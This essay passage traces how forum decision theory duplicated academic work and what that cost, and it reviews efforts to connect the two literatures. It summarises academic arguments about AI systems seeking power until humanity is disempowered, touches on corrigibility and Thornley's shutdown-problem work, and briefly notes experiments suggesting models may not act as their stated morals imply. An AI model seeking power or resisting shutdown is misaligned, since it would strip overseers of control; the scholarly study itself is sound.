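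Merton argued that people make the same discovery because they draw on the same knowledge and work on the same problems. Forum writers and academics both worked from Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and Pearl's diagrams. Academics also duplicated one another, as McAfee and Howard did. Meacham and Dai come closest to a simultaneous discovery, since they reached similar rules within about two years of each other.

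Merton's view also suggests that someone else would have found these ideas if the forum had not. Dai partly agrees. He thinks people might eventually have invented something like UDT without Yudkowsky, but would have treated it as one idea among many. He mentions that Gary Drescher was independently looking for a theory that would take one box and cooperate. Another forum member thought ideas like FDT would have become popular anyway once people began thinking seriously about digital minds and simulations.

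Merton explains why people kept having the same ideas, but not why it took so long for anyone to connect the two literatures. The information scientist Don Swanson studied that problem in the 1980s. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb, tend to have unusually viscous blood. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson put them together and suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, although he was not a doctor and had done no experiments. He called this kind of connection "undiscovered public knowledge".

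Of these cases, UDT most resembles Swanson's example. Philosophers had discussed updateless planning and ways of choosing for one's copies, but according to Dai nobody had combined them in a single theory. Wentworth had less to combine, because the economists had already proved most of what he wanted. Slepnev made his connection through another subject, limited computing time, much as Swanson connected fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome through blood viscosity.

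According to the publication Transformer, researchers in natural language processing have made a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. They have said that newcomers to interpretability do not engage with mainstream academic venues and therefore tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

If they are right, people can duplicate work without looking down on philosophy or asking a very different question, since both groups want to understand how language models work. That makes separate venues a more plausible cause in the decision theory cases too. But this is one group's description of the other, and Transformer does not say how many methods were reinvented or whether the newcomers had searched for earlier work.

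## What the duplication cost and what it produced

A forum writer who proves an old theorem again loses a few days or weeks. Less visibly, the duplication also left mistakes uncorrected, delayed standard objections by years, and led some specialists to stop taking the writers seriously. But the habit of starting afresh also produced some good work.

### Repeated effort

Nobody has added up the hours that forum writers spent on results already in journals. The closest thing to an estimate comes from a 2016 review of work in a neighbouring subject. Before deciding on a grant to MIRI, the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reviewed five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check, and the fifth concerned programs that reason about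 programs like themselves. None was about decision theory, but Soares and Demski were among the authors, and MIRI did this work outside mainstream academia too.

The foundation's technical advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. Part of that difference comes from supervisors' knowledge of what others have already done, and part from their help in choosing problems and checking proofs.

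The expert reports appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the papers is about a forecaster who learns the right answers late. If the answer to question n arrives 2ⁿ steps after the question, then after 1,000 steps the forecaster has seen only nine answers, which may be too few to tell which of several advisers to trust.

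One expert listed nine earlier works on delayed answers, some of which the paper had missed, and said it misdescribed one that it did cite. The expert added that MIRI's researchers could have used an existing framework instead of introducing their own with less clear notation. The proof of the main result also had gaps, but the expert had not seen that result anywhere else.

A second expert who reviewed the same paper knew of no other work on unbounded delays and thought the set-up was too new for there to be earlier work to draw on. If the first expert was right, the second had missed the same literature that MIRI missed. Academic review makes it more likely that someone will notice a repeated result, but doesn't guarantee it.

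Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on a proof-checking system that can reason about itself drew no such complaint. Its outside reviewer found that it built on the right earlier work, especially since one of its authors had done some of that work.

### An error in the case for AI risk

The coherence argument is the clearest example of a lasting error. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley called such arguments "a moderately important part" of the basic case for existential risk from AI. His appendix quotes many papers and posts that relied on them. One quotation sums up the view as "no Dutch booking" implies "VNM axioms" implies "AI risk", where VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.

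The harm the error did depends on how much the case for AI risk relied on it. The commenter who wrote out a small coherence theorem in reply to Thornley thought that coherence alone couldn't support an argument for AI risk, because the argument also has to show that an AI will have goals. The commenter thought there were plausible arguments for this that had nothing to do with coherence. Thornley agreed.

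At least one leading published argument does without coherence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a version by Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the world by 2070:

- It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Agents with the goals we want will be much harder to build than agents that merely look attractive to deploy.
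- Some of the badly designed agents will seek power over people.
- This will grow until humanity has lost all power.
- That will be an existential catastrophe.

None of these claims mentions money pumps or axioms, but the defence of the fourth can still depend on expected utility. People usually defend it by saying that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad notes that, to conclude from this that an AI will pursue power, many of them assume that the AI optimises its goals roughly as an expected utility maximiser does.

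Thorstad sets that assumption aside and disputes the claim on other grounds. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone arguing that AI would cause a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

He doubts that systems that understand morality as well as language models do would go so badly wrong. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. The shutdown experiments he describes elsewhere suggest that this answer is weak evidence of how it would behave.

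Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim about power. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility because that is standard in the field. In a footnote, he mentions the argument from exploitation as a possible justification but says he is sceptical of it.

Tarsney asks what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its goals. Suppose one door leads to outcome A and another leads to a choice between B and C. Each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the second door is the better choice two times in three. If one door offers A or B and the other C or D, we can't predict the agent's choice by counting options. Tarsney proves that such cases are common however one measures power, so we often can't predict what an agent will do from its tendency to seek power. We can predict more when an agent has a chance of absolute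 power, because a door that leads to every outcome is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wants.

The agent in this example needs only a favourite outcome. The full set of axioms matters once the doors lead to lotteries.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the coherence argument fails, though not for Thornley's reason. He suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, but nobody has found one for continuity. He also doubts that a capable AI would always want to make its successors consistent. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that consistently prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, which its maker considers worse. Bales adds that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, so more intelligence need not bring more consistency.

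Like Grace, Bales thinks development will probably still push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where somebody could really exploit them. He also suggests that an AI's goals may sometimes matter more than how it makes decisions.

The case for AI risk can still be made without the coherence argument, but it is harder to make. If the argument had worked, any sufficiently capable AI would have behaved as a maximiser, however people built it. Without it, the case depends on what developers will build and what goals training will produce. Tarsney, for example, expects people to choose to build more goal-directed systems because such systems could do so much valuable work.

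The error may have done more harm to research. Thornley, writing on LessWrong as EJT, says that coherence arguments led MIRI to think it had to assume completeness. He thinks that dropping the assumption makes it possible to design a corrigible agent, which lets people correct it or switch it off. If he is right, the error led researchers to overlook a promising approach for years. But this is his account of MIRI's reasoning, and critics such as Thorstad doubt that the approach's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

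Academics also omit conditions. The economist Naudé (2023), summarising the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, listed completeness, transitivity and continuity but not independence. Naudé was giving background, though, whereas Omohundro's whole derivation depended on the conditions Omohundro omitted.

### Objections that arrived late

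Yudkowsky wrote up timeless decision theory in 2010. Nine years later, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill observed that many rationalists took functional decision theory very seriously while academic decision theorists did not, and that hardly any of the academics had publicly explained why.

Some of what the academics eventually said had been in print for years. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz called Yudkowsky and Soares's criticisms of rival theories "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, Yudkowsky and Soares faulted evidential decision theory for its advice in cases like the smoking lesion, but the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price had already argued that such cases would have to be very unusual. Schwarz's own alternative was an agent that cares about others, and he recommended two books from the 1990s on the idea, *Evolution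 of the Social Contract* by Brian Skyrms and *Ruling Passions* by Simon Blackburn.

By then FDT had supporters who defended it. Schwarz had written that refusing to pay a blackmailer is insane once the threat has arrived. A LessWrong user called dxu replied that you can't assume you are the real victim, because you may be the blackmailer's hypothetical version of you, and very probably are if you refuse to pay. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He understood dxu's point but found no argument that it bears on rational choice.

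Another reader objected that if the father in Schwarz's example, who followed FDT, faced exactly the same choice as his child, then his own father must have faced it too, and so on back forever. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the connection between father and child to be perfect. *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* goes through his criticisms of FDT one by one and calls quite a few of them unfair or plainly wrong.

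The forum essay *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the outcome as an impasse between deeply held intuitions. An earlier exchange might also have ended in an impasse, but it would probably have produced a better paper. Schwarz thought the paper he refereed could have been published after a few more rounds of major revisions.

### Credibility with specialists

Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have. Some researchers were reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. One of the anonymous experts, who had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, wrote that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The expert was still enthusiastic about the general area.

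Philosophers have made similar complaints. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, almost all the philosophers who sympathise with the rationalist community say that its members often make philosophical errors, especially in decision theory.

It is hard to tell how much of this damage came from duplication. Open Philanthropy blamed idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication and some unprofessional behaviour, and listed MIRI's limited contact with academia as a separate concern. Schwarz wrote that the journal rejected the paper on FDT for reasons other than its authors being outsiders.

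The grant decision gives a dollar measure of the lost confidence. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 because of its reservations about the research. The advisers also doubted that the research would be useful, particularly if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, and even perfect citations would not have resolved that doubt.

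The setback did not last either. MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable in general, but reported that two of the papers had led directly to logical induction, a more significant result about logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then recommended $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017), or $1.25 million a year, not far below the sum it had turned down.

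### The case for working independently

Even in 2016, Open Philanthropy had reasons to support MIRI. It credited the institute with writing about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did. It also thought the field benefited from having some people approach the problem in an unusual way.

People who start from scratch may combine subjects that specialists keep separate. Slepnev applied mathematical logic to a question about games, which led to cooperation by Löb's theorem. Dai says updateless decision theory also combined ideas nobody had put together before. But neither combination required ignorance of the earlier work. Petersen had read the relevant philosophers when he combined their ideas into a new result about incomplete preferences.

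Forum writers also asked what to build, a question academics had mostly not asked. Naudé opens his paper with two questions from Oesterheld: which decision theory we want an AI to follow, and how to implement it. He says economists have so far contributed little to the alignment problem, although they had developed much of the theory. Even Schwarz finds it reasonable to ask which decision rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to do well over its lifetime.

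Philosophers took up these questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Elliott Thornley* page lists coherence and corrigibility as his subjects. Bales's article was the first in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, and one of the issue's editors introduced the article in *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* as dealing with matters that LessWrong had often discussed. Bales and Thornley both did new work by finding out what was wrong with the coherence argument.

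Academics have also taken up a result by Oesterheld and another computer scientist, Vincent Conitzer. In their paper *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The seller has already predicted the buyer's choice, with 75 percent accuracy, and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer to leave.

At least one box must contain money, because the seller never expects the buyer to take both. The two boxes' chances of containing $3 therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a chance of 50 percent or more and an expected value of at least $1.50. A causal decision theorist buys that box for $1, expecting to gain at least 50 cents. But the seller predicts her choice correctly three times in four, so the box she buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It is worth 75 cents on average, so she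 loses an average of 25 cents.

In a second version, the seller fills the boxes and then, a day before the sale, offers to call it off for 20 cents. The causal theorist foresees that she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays. She is certain to be 20 cents poorer than if she had turned down every offer.

Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, wrote that this paper and one by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggest that the theory gives problematic advice in some sequences of choices. Philosophers could easily take up the argument because they were already debating the question. Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* had set out related puzzles in 2014. So this success is a reason to ask new questions about AI, but hardly a reason to ignore the literature.

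### What nobody can measure

Estimating the net loss would require knowing what the same people would have done if they had read the literature first. If Slepnev had found the papers on program equilibrium, he could have skipped a theorem that others had already proved and perhaps reached cooperation by proof sooner. Or he might have moved on to something else because he thought academics had dealt with the problem.

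The evidence is mixed. Howard described the remaining difficulty in 1988, and Slepnev seems to have been the first to overcome it by proof, 22 years later, without having read Howard. This suggests that knowing the literature did not lead people to the answer, although few of those who knew it may have been looking. On the other hand, Slepnev's collaborators still wrote their own paper after finding the literature.

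The record is also incomplete. Posts that led to something are easy to find, but nobody has counted the drafts that writers abandoned after finding an earlier paper, or the newcomers who lost interest when an expert told them their idea was old. Nobody knows how many academics read one careless post, decided they had nothing to learn from the forum, and never mentioned it.

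## Attempts to connect the two literatures

In 2019 Dai suggested that philosophers might be neglecting AI alignment because they didn't know which of its problems they could work on. He posted a list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, with decision theory at the top. Since then, funders have paid philosophers to study the forum literature, researchers have started a journal, and one forum user has tried to match forum terms to academic ones.

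Dai's list included "logical counterfactuals" and "open source game theory", without explanations or references. A philosopher who worked on counterpossibles might not have recognised "logical counterfactuals" as the same topic. The moderator who promoted the post suggested adding more detail and links to help newcomers.

Readers also disagreed about what philosophers should do. One commenter's list had almost nothing in common with Dai's, and began with the question of what it means to call something an agent. The commenter thought definitions based on utility functions didn't help much, but Dai found them appealing and pointed to their success in economics. Thornley took up a closely related question four years later, during a fellowship set up to get philosophers working on AI safety.

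### Paying philosophers to read the forum

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months. According to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, fellows were to find an unclear concept in the AI safety literature, analyse it with the help of the relevant philosophy, and publish the result. The guest speakers included Greaves and Lara Buchak, a philosopher known for her alternative to expected utility theory, as well as the AI researchers Shah and Krueger. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 to fund the fellowship, an unrelated workshop and some competition prizes.

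The fellows wrote eighteen papers. Thornley's criticism of the coherence argument was one of the first drafts to appear, in February 2023. During the fellowship he also proved his theorems on the shutdown problem, and Gallow wrote a paper on whether AI systems with different goals would all seek power. Many of the other papers had little to do with decision theory and covered subjects such as deception by AI systems and whether language models could replace human research participants.

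The fellowship addressed two of the causes of duplication. It gave philosophers a reason to read work outside their usual journals, and it gave forum readers good philosophy to read. But it did not guarantee that fellows would connect their ideas to earlier work. Gustafsson, not Thornley, linked Thornley's policy to the Conservative Approach, in a comment on the forum. Other fellows also posted drafts there for feedback, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*.

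A later programme, FIG, asked for less time. In spring 2025 it advertised for postgraduate students and specialists in decision theory and game theory to spend five to ten hours a week applying academic philosophy to AI safety. Participants could read McClennen in that time, but probably couldn't become experts in both literatures.

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 and held 20 academic workshops. It lists thirteen philosophical works on risks from AI, including Bales's article on exploitation and four works by Thornley on shutdown. The list also includes *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which MacAskill and Oesterheld published with three co-authors in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2021. They argued that someone unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory should often follow the evidential one, because more can be at stake if evidential theory is right. If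 the universe contains many people who reason as you do, evidential theory counts your choice as evidence about what all of them will do. MacAskill, a critic of functional decision theory (FDT), thus helped bring the idea of choosing for one's distant copies into one of philosophy's leading journals.

The institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its former members can still work on both literatures, but doctoral students who want to do so have one fewer place to study.

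### Journals and proceedings

Cambridge has hosted conferences on decision theory and AI since 2015. Researchers who meet there can quickly discover that they are working on the same problem, but people who read about the problem years later need a publication. The fellowship led to a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, edited by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks. In 2024 the journal also published Thornley's paper on the shutdown problem, with the subtitle "An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists", which made it clear that the paper was also for academics who ignore LessWrong.

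Special issues help with Greaves's complaint that forum theories are too imprecise to evaluate, but only if someone is willing to write the papers, and Dai dislikes writing them. The forum post *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field and that peer review forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One reader replied that academia might solve alignment in a hundred years, but people needed a solution in ten. Another thought that the best place for a project depended on the project and the person, and the post's writer agreed.

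The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment, wanted to publish research with the speed of a forum and the scrutiny of a journal. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) lists the complaints that academics and alignment researchers make about each other, including that alignment researchers reinvent the wheel, and says there is substantial truth in many of them. The organisers took more than eight months to publish nine papers from their 2024 conference, a delay they called "silly".

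Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, chosen at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This is a poor way to detect repeated results, because two random reviewers at an alignment conference might have found Wentworth's conjecture about committees as new as he did.

Some of the same people then started the *Alignment Journal*, which opened for submissions in October 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, *The Alignment Journal*, 2026). It pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of their views with each paper, so readers can learn about a precedent even if the paper discusses it only briefly.

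The Alignment Journal especially aims to connect alignment with several other subjects, including decision theory, game theory and agent foundations. Kosoy is one of its senior editors, and its advisers include Christiano and Conitzer. Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, which is part of a computer science department, so questions about programs that cooperate can be studied there without a special venue.

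The journal's acceptance criteria may matter more than its board. It will accept work that translates or synthesises existing ideas, even if the work is not new in the usual sense, but it rejects surveys "without deep synthesis". A list of matching terms would therefore not be enough, but someone could submit a paper setting out exactly where updateless decision theory agrees with McClennen and Meacham. A philosophy journal might find such a paper too derivative, and a forum writer would get little credit for it.

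One of the first papers that the Alignment Journal listed as under review would test the journal's ability to find the right reviewers. The paper is about when a person can safely let a panel of AI agents approve another agent's actions, even if none of the agents fully shares her goals. Requiring every panel member to approve is safe if her utility can be written as a weighted sum of the panel members' utilities, with no negative weights, plus a term that is not negative for any possible proposal.

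For example, suppose two reviewers have utilities u₁ and u₂, and each approves any proposal that raises its own utility above what the present plan gives. If the person's utility is 2u₁ + u₂, she gains from any proposal that both approve. If her utility is u₁ − u₂, both reviewers will approve a proposal that raises u₁ by 1 and u₂ by 3, and she will lose 2.

The paper's result closely resembles Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, in which a group that follows its members' preferences whenever they are unanimous must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The paper goes further by covering panels that tolerate some disapproval, reviewers who vote strategically, and long sequences of actions. Its abstract does not mention Harsanyi, but abstracts seldom name precedents. A reviewer who knows social choice theory could say how much of the result is new, but neither of the paper's two reviewers had been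 found when the journal listed it.

### A public table of matching terms

In a 2024 thread, Arepo proposed a remedy that would take less work. Some forum members would name a concept, others would reply with its academic counterpart and references, and Arepo would collect the answers in a public spreadsheet. Critics could use the spreadsheet to show that the community reinvents existing ideas, and defenders could point to concepts for which nobody had found a match.

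Arepo started the thread with about ten concepts. Several drew no replies, including "scout mindset", a forum name for wanting to see things as they are. A concept may have gone unmatched because it is original or because nobody who knew its counterpart read the thread, so missing matches are weak evidence of originality. Arepo never linked to a finished spreadsheet in the thread. One reader had suggested using a wiki, because a spreadsheet that depends on one editor soon goes out of date.

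Anthony DiGiovanni contributed the entry most relevant to decision theory. It matched updateless decision theory with resolute choice, and "logical decision theory" (a family that includes FDT) with Spohn's version of causal decision theory. DiGiovanni took both matches from an earlier forum comment, so the table could have spread knowledge that a few forum members already had, even if it produced no new matches. DiGiovanni also warned that neither forum theory had a clear formal specification and that people used "updateless decision theory" in different senses.

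A two-column table that matches terms from the two literatures has no place to record how the matched theories differ. An entry equating updateless decision theory with resolute choice would usefully point Dai's readers to McClennen. It would also suggest that the two theories are the same, although a resolute agent can violate the independence axiom and Dai's agent can't. The table would need a third column for the differences, and filling it in would take about as much expertise as writing a short paper.

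Forum members also disagreed about what counts as reinvention. One said that a popular post about economic growth in poor countries proposed four person-years of analysis that development economists were already doing. Another replied that the post mentioned development economics eleven times and cited its literature, so it was hardly a reinvention. A third offered the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account, as an example of reinvention because psychologists have many theories of empathy and morality. But the term came from moral philosophy, where Peter Singer had introduced it in 1981 and it had been mainstream for years.

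Voting made matters worse by adding opinions to a table meant to settle arguments with references. Arepo asked people not to vote down the entries, since even a concept with no match would be useful information. People also used a separate button to disagree with entries that consisted only of a concept's name. One reader took these votes to mean that the community had not reinvented that concept, and another was confused about what they meant.

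### Infra-Bayesianism and imprecise probability

Kosoy and Alexander Appel used both vocabularies to describe infra-Bayesianism, a theory they introduced on the forum in 2020 for agents that cannot assign a sensible probability to everything. An ordinary Bayesian learner needs the truth, or something very close to it, to be among the hypotheses it considers. A machine that is part of the world it studies can't store a complete description of that world, so it often won't meet this condition.

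An infra-Bayesian agent can consider a set of probability distributions and judge each action by its worst expected value across the set. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this kind of rule in 1989, and the statistician Peter Walley published a standard book on imprecise probability in 1991. Unlike Bewley's agent, which also uses a set of probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent has no preferential gaps, because it gives every action a single worst-case score.

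An urn is the easiest way to illustrate what the forum version adds. It contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can choose a bet that pays $90 if a ball drawn at random is red or yellow, or one that pays $90 if it is black or yellow. The first bet might be worth only $30 on average, since there may be no yellow balls. The second is worth $60 whatever the proportions, so you choose it.

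Now you learn that the ball is not yellow. If you update every possible mixture by Bayes' rule, the second bet might be worth nothing, since there may be no black balls. The first is still worth at least $30. So you would pay to swap the second bet for the first, even though you knew beforehand that you might learn this.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal by keeping a record of what each bet would have paid on the branch you have ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a payoff f under one member of the set as

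λE(f) + b

E(f) is the expected payoff under that member's probabilities, λ is a weight, and b is an offset for the value of the branches already ruled out. In the urn, b is $90 times the probability of yellow. With the offset included, the first bet is still worth $30 in the worst case and the second $60, so you keep the second, as you would have planned before the draw. A resolute or updateless agent would do the same.

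In a paper at a reinforcement learning conference workshop, Aryal and colleagues cite Walley and the philosopher Isaac Levi, who helped establish the use of sets of probabilities in 1980. They explain that infra-Bayesianism goes beyond applying this earlier work because its basic objects include the offset as well as the probabilities. Their program takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

Kosoy and Appel already knew the established term, since their introductory post described the theory as building on imprecise probability. Kosoy later led with that term in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The thesis studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Each option has a "credal set", the usual academic name for a set of probability distributions, and an adversary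 may pick a different member of the set each round. Kosoy measured the agent's performance against a "lower prevision", Walley's term for a guaranteed expected value.

The thesis doesn't use the word "infra-Bayesian" in its title or abstract, so a statistician searching for work on imprecise probability could find it without having heard of LessWrong. Aryal and colleagues chose a title that will instead attract people who know the forum theory, but they make up for it by explaining in about a paragraph how that theory relates to imprecise probability. Their explanation is more informative than an entry in a table because they give the difference as well as the match.

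### Asking a machine whether it is new

Slepnev and LaVictoire probably missed the work on program equilibrium because they didn't know its name. Someone using a language model can search by description instead, for example by asking whether anybody has studied two programs that read each other's code and cooperate if the code matches.

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that had listed them as open, objected that "open" there meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed rather than solving the problems itself, but mathematicians saw how useful such searches can be. Wentworth had called his problem "wide-open" in much the same sense as Bloom's website, and a similar search might have led him to the theorem by Dubra, Maccheroni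 and Ok.

A search can also mislead. The commenter who asked ChatGPT about representative agents in 2023 was left 90 percent sure of an answer that was only partly right. Today's models are much better, but someone who gets a confident "no" may still stop looking too soon.

Someone who finds a similar paper also has to work out what the new work adds. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave each of its 22,977 submissions an AI-written review, for less than a dollar per paper. According to the Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with a particularly large advantage in finding technical errors. But the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance.

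Journals already use software to check that every cited paper exists, but that would not have helped Wentworth, whose problem was a missing citation. Newer tools, which are only starting to become reliable, check whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for. One of these might have helped with the coherence argument by showing that Green assumed completeness and Omohundro, in his variant of the argument, did not.

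The *Alignment Journal* plans to use language models to find reviewers, partly because the models can translate concepts between fields. This seems sensible, because an editor can easily ignore a bad suggestion, and a good one means that an economist who knows the literature will read the paper before it is published.

None of this helps writers who don't think to ask, such as the people who tried to reconstruct timeless decision theory from Yudkowsky's hints. But a search that might once have taken a week in an unfamiliar library now takes a few minutes, so a reader can do it instead and post the result in the comments.
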